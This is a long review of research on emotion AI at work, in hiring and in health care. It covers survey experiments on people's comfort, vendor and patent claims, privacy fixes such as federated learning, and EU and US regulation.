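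The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, between October 2021 and February 2022. The representative sample had 300 people, and a separate sample had 385 people with at least one of the marginalised identities described above. The researchers told all participants to assume they had consented to the recording, and that the employer or provider would keep the information indefinitely but wouldn't share it unless the scenario specified otherwise.

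In the representative sample, average comfort with emotion AI at work was 32.5, even with consent and confidentiality assumed. In health care it was 49.7, almost the middle of the scale. Roemmich and Andalibi describe participants as generally uncomfortable in both settings, which fits the workplace average better than the health care one. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 32 points in each setting.

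Participants preferred analysis of speech and text to analysis of their faces, by 2.7 points at work and 4.1 in health care. One passage in the manuscript's introduction states the opposite, but the estimates are clear. The purpose of the analysis made a larger difference. The table shows how selected purposes changed comfort in the representative sample, compared with giving the employer or provider "data-driven insights" into people's wellbeing. Parentheses mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

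| Purpose of the inference | Work | Health care |
|---|---|---|
| Detect risk of harming others | +6.4 | (−0.3) |
| Share with academic researchers | +4.2 | −2.6 |
| Detect risk of self-harm | +3.2 | (−0.3) |
| Infer mental health of the group only | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| Identify people who need support, to plan resources | +2.2 | (−1.2) |
| Diagnose neurological disorders early | (+0.6) | +2.2 |
| Assess work performance or overall health | (−0.9) | (−1.9) |
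| Infer each person's mental health | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Develop a chatbot that conducts therapy | (+1.7) | −7.9 |

The most acceptable workplace purpose was detecting people who might harm others. Some of the written answers suggest that participants may have pictured the software watching a threatening coworker rather than themselves. In health care, the therapy chatbot was the least acceptable purpose, but participants rated it before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and attitudes may have changed since.

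Comfort varied much more with trust than with purpose. In the representative sample, each additional point of trust in how an employer handles sensitive information was associated with 0.54 points more comfort at work. Two people 50 points apart on trust would therefore differ by 27 points in predicted comfort, whereas the workplace purposes with the highest and lowest comfort were only about 10 points apart. However, the researchers varied the purposes but only measured trust, so they can't tell whether trust makes people comfortable or whether both reflect a general attitude towards employers.

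The manuscript also includes "predicted comfort" figures that make health care look less acceptable than work. These are based on a reference person who appears to have no trust in the employer or provider. Because trust raises comfort, the figures understate how comfortable a typical patient would be, and the averages are a better guide.

### Should privacy theory include purpose?

Under contextual integrity, a privacy norm has five parts: the type of information, who it is about, who sends it, who receives it and the conditions under which it is shared. Roemmich and Andalibi argue that purpose should be a sixth. They tried to hold the five parts constant within each setting, and comfort still changed with the purpose.

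The experiment supports this less strongly than it might appear from the table, because some purposes also changed one of the five parts. Sharing inferences with academic researchers adds a recipient, and inferring only a group's mental health changes the type of information. Assessing an employee's performance and identifying employees who need support are easier to compare, because the employer receives information about the same people in both cases. Comfort differed by about three points between these two purposes, a real but modest effect.

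A defender of the existing theory could also treat purpose as one of the conditions on which information flows, such as a condition that an employer use the data only to plan support. The disagreement would then be partly about how to classify purpose. Still, listing purpose separately would have a practical advantage, because anyone assessing a system would have to state what the inferences were for. An employee who agreed to monitoring for wellbeing could then object if the same employer used the results to decide promotions, even though the data had never left the company.

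This study is less settled than the two papers based on the written answers. The manuscript's cover note lists it as under revision for ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction, which had not yet accepted it. Roemmich also included the experiment as a chapter in her 2025 dissertation.

### Eleven settings and a confusing result about identity

UMSI News' *Feeling unheard* (2025), a summary from Andalibi's school, describes a later survey of nearly 600 people in the United States by researchers including Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber, a research fellow at the school. The survey covered many more settings: work, job interviews, education, health care, border control, cars, social media, children's toys, public places, consumer research and personal pursuits.

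Comfort was low in all 11 settings. It was highest in health care, which agrees with the earlier experiment, and unease was especially common about social media, job interviews and consumer research. People were somewhat more comfortable with systems that detect happiness or surprise than with those that detect other emotions.

The summary describes marginalised communities, "such as minorities and individuals with disabilities", as significantly less comfortable. But it also reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews. These statements conflict if "minorities" means racial minorities, but they could both be true if it means other groups, such as gender minorities.

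Roemmich and Andalibi's experiment suggests that "marginalised" is too broad a category. The marginalised and general-population samples had almost identical average comfort (32.50 and 32.55 at work, 49.70 and 50.02 in health care), although the cover note describes marginalised participants as consistently more concerned about privacy. Within the marginalised sample, with trust and the other measured factors held equal, Black participants were about 7 points more comfortable than white participants in both settings, while Asian participants were 8 points less comfortable at work. Transgender and non-binary participants were 15 points less comfortable than men in health care, but this estimate comes from only 44 people, so its exact size is uncertain.

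Greater comfort among Black participants doesn't necessarily mean that they expect less harm, because comfort scores don't show why people feel comfortable. Roemmich and Andalibi cite research suggesting that people under heavy surveillance may become resigned to it and underestimate its risks. Or people who have faced discrimination may be comparing the software with a prejudiced manager rather than a fair one. One Black woman in the workplace survey thought emotion AI might get past "the common problems of discrimination", while another worried that its programmers would build in their own biases.

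*Distinguishing Emotion AI* (2025), by Ingber and colleagues, examines how people's perceptions depend on the input data, on who receives the emotion data and on identity.

### Harms across four settings

The table below combines the surveys with the interviews on work, hiring and social media. "Experienced" means at least one person described something that had happened to them under emotion AI, and "anticipated" means people expected or feared it.

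| Harm | Work | Hiring | Health care | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy loss | Experienced: monitoring of face and voice | Anticipated: sale or leak of results | Anticipated: misuse of inferences | Anticipated: exposure of intimate feelings |
| Misjudgement | Anticipated: employers accept wrong labels | Anticipated: inaccurate assessment | Anticipated: wrong diagnosis | Anticipated: wrong inferences about mood |
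| Discrimination | Second-hand: pregnant colleague pushed out; also anticipated | Anticipated: women expected to smile more | Anticipated: biased treatment | Anticipated: costlier insurance |
| Emotional labour | Experienced: prompts to smile | Experienced: unnatural displays for the software | Not a main theme | Not a main theme |
| Psychological harm | Experienced: constant worry | Experienced: distress | Anticipated: effects of false alarms | Anticipated: deepening low mood |
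| Loss of autonomy | Experienced: consent required to keep a job | Not a main theme | Anticipated: software replaces the patient's voice | Anticipated: manipulation by advertisers |

All of the first-hand accounts come from work and hiring, the only settings in which the researchers recruited people who knew that emotion AI had assessed them. Even there, the evidence is limited to six workers and 14 job seekers. The lack of first-hand accounts of harm in health care and on social media therefore reflects who took part, and doesn't show that those settings are safer.

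Misjudgement is listed as anticipated in every column, even though it is among the most common fears in the workplace survey. This may be because people rarely see their labels. A rejected candidate who never learns that software rated them as unenthusiastic cannot report being misjudged. Emotional labour is much easier to notice because the person doing it feels the effort.

The perceived benefits also differ by setting. Workers and patients mostly hoped that someone would notice a problem and help. Some social media users saw value in academic research and in support for other people, and job seekers valued the convenience of remote interviews. None of these studies tested whether the hoped-for benefits or the feared harms occurred.

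### From discomfort to harm

How uncomfortable people feel about a system may not reflect how much it harms them. Someone may be uneasy about a system that would catch their dementia early, or comfortable with one that later leads their employer to deny them a promotion. They may also not know the system exists. Andalibi wrote in The Conversation that over half of large US employers use emotion AI to infer employees' internal states. If so, some respondents who thought such software was hypothetical may already have been subject to it at work.

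Ratings of an imagined system, like responses to the interview scenarios, are weak evidence of how people would feel after months under a real one. Corvite and colleagues cite evidence that people often act as they say they would in such scenarios, but argue that their findings don't depend on this because they were studying attitudes. That is a fair defence of the survey, but attitudes don't show how many workers emotion AI would make ill.

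The scenarios probably made emotion AI look better than it would in practice. Participants assumed that they had consented and that their information would usually stay confidential, and none of the 14 purposes was to discipline or dismiss anyone. An average of 32.5 under those conditions is good evidence that many people don't want employers to infer their emotions, even for helpful reasons. That matters whether or not harm follows, particularly at work, where people who refuse may lose their jobs. Discomfort can also become a harm in itself when employees know they are being monitored, since those who dislike it have to live with it all day.

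It is less clear how much of the discomfort is specific to emotion AI. The scenarios involved recordings of people's "daily activities and device use", which many workers would dislike even if no software analysed their feelings. In a pilot with 25 people, the researchers found that comments concerned emotion inferences rather than monitoring in general, but the main experiment had no scenario with the same recordings but without emotion inference. Adding one would show how much the inference itself reduces comfort.

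Measuring harm would require following people who are subject to these systems. A company with several call centres could introduce emotion AI at some of them first, keep the existing monitoring at the others, and compare stress, sick leave, resignations and promotions over a year. Researchers could also check whether the agents who were most uncomfortable at the start fared worst.

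## Patents, vendor claims, technical privacy fixes and regulation

People subjected to emotion AI often can't tell what a system records or who receives its labels. Andalibi and several co-authors have therefore also studied vendors' websites, patent applications and engineering papers, in which developers describe their own work. These documents show what developers promise, but not whether a product works or employers use it as described.

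### What vendors tell employers

Roemmich, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Values in Emotion Artificial Intelligence Hiring Services*, analysed the websites of 229 companies that offered to infer job candidates' emotions or related traits. Few of these companies used the term "emotion AI". Retorio, for example, called its product "behavioral analytics AI". So four researchers checked the websites of 3,195 human resources vendors between May and July 2021 to find companies that qualified, and about 7% did.

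The vendors offered to solve three problems: inaccurate hiring decisions, candidates who don't fit the company, and candidates who aren't authentic. ZappyHire advertised a 72% improvement in hiring accuracy. QPage claimed that choosing the right talent was "well beyond ordinary comprehension" and should be left to software.

Many vendors called their products objective because the software applies the same criteria to everyone, yet some also let employers customise those criteria. The researchers call this subjective hiring at scale. For example, a rule that rejected everyone who didn't smile would be consistent, and candidates would have no way of knowing it existed.

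In her Interactions essay, Andalibi describes all 229 companies as providers of emotion AI. The study describes them more cautiously, because the researchers couldn't confirm that every product used it. Some of the products they cite infer personality or "culture fit", or analyse the sentiment of employees' writing. The figure is therefore better read as a count of vendors making such claims than of working emotion AI products.

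### What inventors put in patent applications

Patent applications are more detailed than websites because applicants have to explain how an invention works and why it is useful. For *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (2023), Boyd and Andalibi searched US applications in December 2020 and found 879 for technology that analysed emotions automatically. Of these, 86 mentioned using the technology on workers or job candidates. IBM had filed 16 of the 86, more than any other company.

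Most of the applications gave little or no detail about training data, but many confidently claimed to reveal internal states, including ones that workers were trying to hide. This goes well beyond what Picard claims for her field. Many also treated the system's estimates as facts on which to base decisions as serious as hiring, firing or calling the police. In one application, an employer could use inferred states such as stress, anger and disrespect to decide whom to lay off and whom to promote.

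Applicants have a commercial reason to claim as many uses as possible, and Boyd and Andalibi included patent applications that mentioned the workplace only as an example. The study therefore shows that inventors thought employers might want to use emotion AI for dismissals, not that any employer has done so.

Companies have kept filing patents since the study ended. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) mentions a Microsoft patent on recording expressions and body language in meetings, and Amazon and Nvidia patents on inferring emotions from voice or audio. In August 2026, news reports said Meta had patented a wearable device that analyses the wearer's emotions from their voice and surroundings.

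In *Patent Applications as Glimpses into the Sociotechnical Imaginary*, Nadia Karizat and colleagues (2024) similarly studied patent applications for mental health monitoring. Andalibi cites the paper in her essay when she lists what proponents promise in health care: diagnosis without the provider's bias, better care, easier communication between patients and providers, and greater wellbeing.

Andalibi finds it striking that developers often advertise emotion AI as improving the same things people fear it will damage. For instance, vendors promise better performance, while workers expect that trying to make the system read them favourably will distract them. Neither the documents nor the surveys measured performance, so they can't show who is right.

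### Sixty-two attempts to fix privacy

In *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025) reviewed engineers' attempts, published between 2019 and 2024, to redesign emotion AI so that it threatens privacy less. They searched three major collections of computing research, followed up references, and narrowed 3,815 papers to the 62 that addressed privacy with a technical method. The introduction gives the total as 61, but the methods and results use 62, and 62 fits the 3,753 exclusions they report.

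Of the 62 papers, 39 described input data as sensitive, most often recordings of faces or speech. Only six discussed the sensitivity of emotion inferences. One compared inferring people's emotions in public without their knowledge to eavesdropping, and another noted that employees working from home may not want to share how they feel. This imbalance matters because protecting a recording doesn't give people control over whether others infer their emotions, which is part of emotional privacy.

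About a third of the papers (21) treated privacy as data security, assuming that people's privacy is safe if nobody can steal or leak the input data. Another 14 aimed to protect private information, usually a person's identity or demographic characteristics. Thirteen papers treated privacy mainly as an obstacle, because people's reluctance to share data left developers with too little training data.

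Many of the fixes were designed to preserve emotion inference. Some used adversarial learning, which trains a model to discard information such as age or gender while keeping what it needs to infer emotion. Others replaced sensitive inputs with ones that seemed less intrusive. Bethge and colleagues inferred drivers' emotions partly from weather and traffic rather than from faces or voices. This avoids filming drivers, but if it works, the company still learns their mood, and drivers have less reason to suspect it. Bethge and colleagues' paper was the only one of the 62 to include a user study, and it let drivers choose which data the system could collect.

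In two papers, researchers tried to block emotion inference. Testa and colleagues added noise to speech to stop software from recognising the speaker's emotion. Low and colleagues altered images of faces to hide micro-expressions, the brief involuntary expressions that appear when people try to suppress a feeling. Such tools are most useful to people who control their own devices. The owner of a smart speaker might be able to add the noise, but a call-centre agent whose employer supplies the headset probably couldn't.

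The counts cover only what the papers discuss. An engineer writing about encryption may think emotions are private without mentioning it, and a method that prevents data theft can still be successful even if it doesn't restrain managers. Chowdhary and colleagues accept that such methods can be part of a solution. Their criticism applies better to the field as a whole than to individual papers, since only two papers try to prevent the inference and the literature therefore offers little help to people who object to it.

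### What federated learning protects

Federated learning, the most common method for preventing the exposure of input data, shows what such a fix can and can't do. Suppose, for illustration, that a company wants to train emotion AI on the calls of 200 agents. Normally it would copy all the recordings to a central server. With federated learning, each agent's computer trains its own copy of the model on that agent's recordings and sends back only the model's updated weights, the numbers that determine its output. The server then combines them:

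w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n₂₀₀w₂₀₀) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₂₀₀)

Here w₁ stands for the weights from the first agent's computer and n₁ for the number of recordings on it, so an agent with 300 recordings has three times as much influence as one with 100. The recordings never leave the agents' computers.

This reduces the risk of a mass leak, because someone who broke into the central server would find a model instead of 200 people's conversations. The model's weights can still carry traces of the data used to train it. Developers can reduce this remaining risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the result. In the basic form of differential privacy, including an agent's recordings can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely as it would be without them, where the developer chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the result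 can be at most about 10.5% more likely.

The trained model then runs on the agent's next call, labels the agent "irritated", and sends the label to the manager. The recording is still on the agent's computer and the mathematical guarantee still holds, but the manager can use the label, correct or not, to deny the agent a promotion.

Federated learning could even lead to more emotion inference. Four of the reviewed papers used it to overcome a shortage of training data caused by privacy concerns. Storing the emotion label only on the agent's computer, where only the agent could see it, would keep it from the manager. But an employer that bought the software to supervise staff would have little reason to agree to this, so whether to require it is a question for regulation.

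### Andalibi's proposals

Andalibi wants US law to treat emotion data as sensitive. Her definition covers direct statements, such as "I am sad", and inferences, such as those drawn from the posts about depression that someone has liked. It would therefore cover a label such as "irritated", which most technical fixes don't change. The data would count even if they didn't identify the person. But the definition is very broad, because most personal messages reveal some emotion, and an email provider that merely stored them would hold sensitive data. A narrower rule could apply only when an organisation uses data to infer emotions, regardless of the type of data.

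She also argues that privacy over one's emotions should be a civil right, extending the legal scholar Danielle Citron's argument for a right to intimate privacy, partly because it is unclear how people can meaningfully consent to emotion AI. The call-centre staff had to sign a consent form to keep their jobs, so such a right would help them only if signing the form couldn't waive it.

The US Patent and Trademark Office currently asks whether an invention is new, useful and non-obvious. Andalibi proposes expanding the test of usefulness so that applicants might have to show how they had evaluated their technology, on which populations and with what results. This could expose weak claims early, but it wouldn't keep weak products off the market, because a company doesn't need a patent to sell its product. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, so if the office rejected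 an application, the applicant and its competitors could all use the invention.

Andalibi also wants the patent office to require and regulate audits before deployment, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical products. Audits are a sound idea, but an agency with power over sales or employment practices would be better placed to enforce them.

Andalibi proposes that developers ask whether emotion AI is the solution to a problem such as poor worker wellbeing, which may have deeper causes in how a company organises work. Chowdhary and colleagues go further and suggest that researchers could refuse to design emotion AI, or use their skills to design against it.

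### What the EU bans

Andalibi's essay dates the EU's ban on emotion AI in workplaces and education to 1 August 2024, the day the AI Act entered into force. Under Article 113, the Act's prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025. The penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 extend the workplace ban to recruitment. In their call centre example, an employer may not use webcams and voice analysis to track agents' anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from tracking customers' anger.

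Under the same guidelines, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. It does not cover software that infers an agent's mood from the words of a chat. This gap is significant because El-Tawil and colleagues' results for valence suggest that text can be at least as revealing as a voice.

Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition from biometric data but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act also requires organisations to tell people when they are exposed to such a system, except in some law enforcement uses.

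The Decoder reports that MorphCast, an emotion AI vendor, responded to the workplace ban by moving its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area. The move brings the company closer to customers who face no such ban, but it still can't sell banned products to European employers, because the Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU.

### What US law covers

The United States has no federal law written for emotion AI. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a study of US policy, found that Congress had only one substantive discussion of the technology after a 2020 hearing. Senator Ron Wyden called emotion AI "bunk science" in 2023, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, defended some of it as "emerging experimental" work.

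Older federal laws apply to some uses of emotion AI. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which it defines to include voice stress analysers. Software that judges whether a candidate is being honest might therefore already be illegal, though software that labels a worker "irritated" probably isn't. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive business practices, such as inventing an accuracy figure, but that wouldn't help a worker whose feelings the software had inferred correctly.

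States and cities have added rules for particular uses. In Illinois, employers who use AI to analyse video interviews must explain its use and get applicants' consent. Since August 2025, the state has also barred licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. The EU ban doesn't cover therapy. California's employment regulations state that software analysing applicants' voices or facial expressions may discriminate against protected groups.

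New York City requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, so a tool that selected people at random could do very well. If it selected 20% of men and 20% of women, the ratio would be 0.20 / 0.20 = 1, the ideal result, even though the tool had measured nothing about them. An audit of emotion AI would also have to check whether the emotion labels were correct.

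The table compares Andalibi's proposals with the law as described above. It also includes the EU's general data protection law, which gives special protection to some kinds of data.

| Proposal | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Treat emotion data as sensitive | Partly: data protection law lists health data and biometric identification, but not emotions | No federal rule |
| Make emotional privacy a civil right | General rights to private life and data protection | No specific federal right |
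| Require evidence in patent applications | Not part of the AI Act | Not required as she proposes |
| Audit before deployment | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, once those duties apply | Local rules, such as New York City's bias audits |
| Restrict use in high-stakes settings | Ban at work and in education, with exceptions | Scattered state rules, such as Illinois's for therapy |

### Exceptions for medicine and safety

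Supporters of exceptions can point to uses that protect the person being monitored, such as alerting an employer that a lorry driver is about to fall asleep or giving a patient with depression early warning of a relapse. The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition doesn't cover the driver's case, because the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion. The ban applies only at work and in education, so monitoring the patient in ordinary health care wouldn't need an exception either.

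The exceptions therefore matter mainly when an employer or a school wants to use emotion AI for someone's health or safety. The Commission interprets them narrowly, and under its guidelines an employer can't rely on the medical exception to monitor staff for stress or burnout. This protects workers from surveillance presented as care, but it also rules out some of what respondents to the workplace survey hoped for, such as an employer noticing who needed support.

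Andalibi replies that a medical purpose doesn't make emotion AI harmless. Patients could still lose influence over their own care, so she wants US regulation to follow the EU's and then extend to settings such as health care. She doesn't specify in the essay whether that means a ban. A complete ban would stop patients from using even a system they chose themselves. A rule would answer her objection more directly if it required patients to opt in and barred clinicians from letting a label override what a patient tells them.

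### Guidelines instead of bans

Some researchers would rather manage the risks of emotion AI than ban it. According to RTInsights' *Emotion AI Researchers Question Accuracy, Call For Regulation*, the research institute AI Now called for a ban on emotion recognition in all high-stakes decisions, while other researchers preferred a more measured approach. In 2021, Javier Hernandez, Picard and colleagues proposed 12 guidelines under which developers should communicate responsibly about what a system does, obtain informed consent, adapt the system to its setting and limit the harm from errors. Under guidelines like these, a patient's own monitoring app can be treated differently from a manager's dashboard, whereas a ban on the technology would remove both.

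Boyd and Andalibi object that the guidelines don't draw on empirical research, and report that the patent applications frequently violated existing ethical guidelines, for instance by treating estimates as facts. The applications date from 1998 to 2020, so the applicants couldn't have known about the 2021 guidelines. The violations therefore show how much developers would have to change, but not whether they would ignore the guidelines.

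Informed consent is the harder problem for workplace guidelines. Boyd and Andalibi note that workers who are told about surveillance can't necessarily opt out without consequences. Guidelines may be enough for a patient who can say no and receive the same care, but a call-centre agent who can't safely refuse needs a law that binds the employer.
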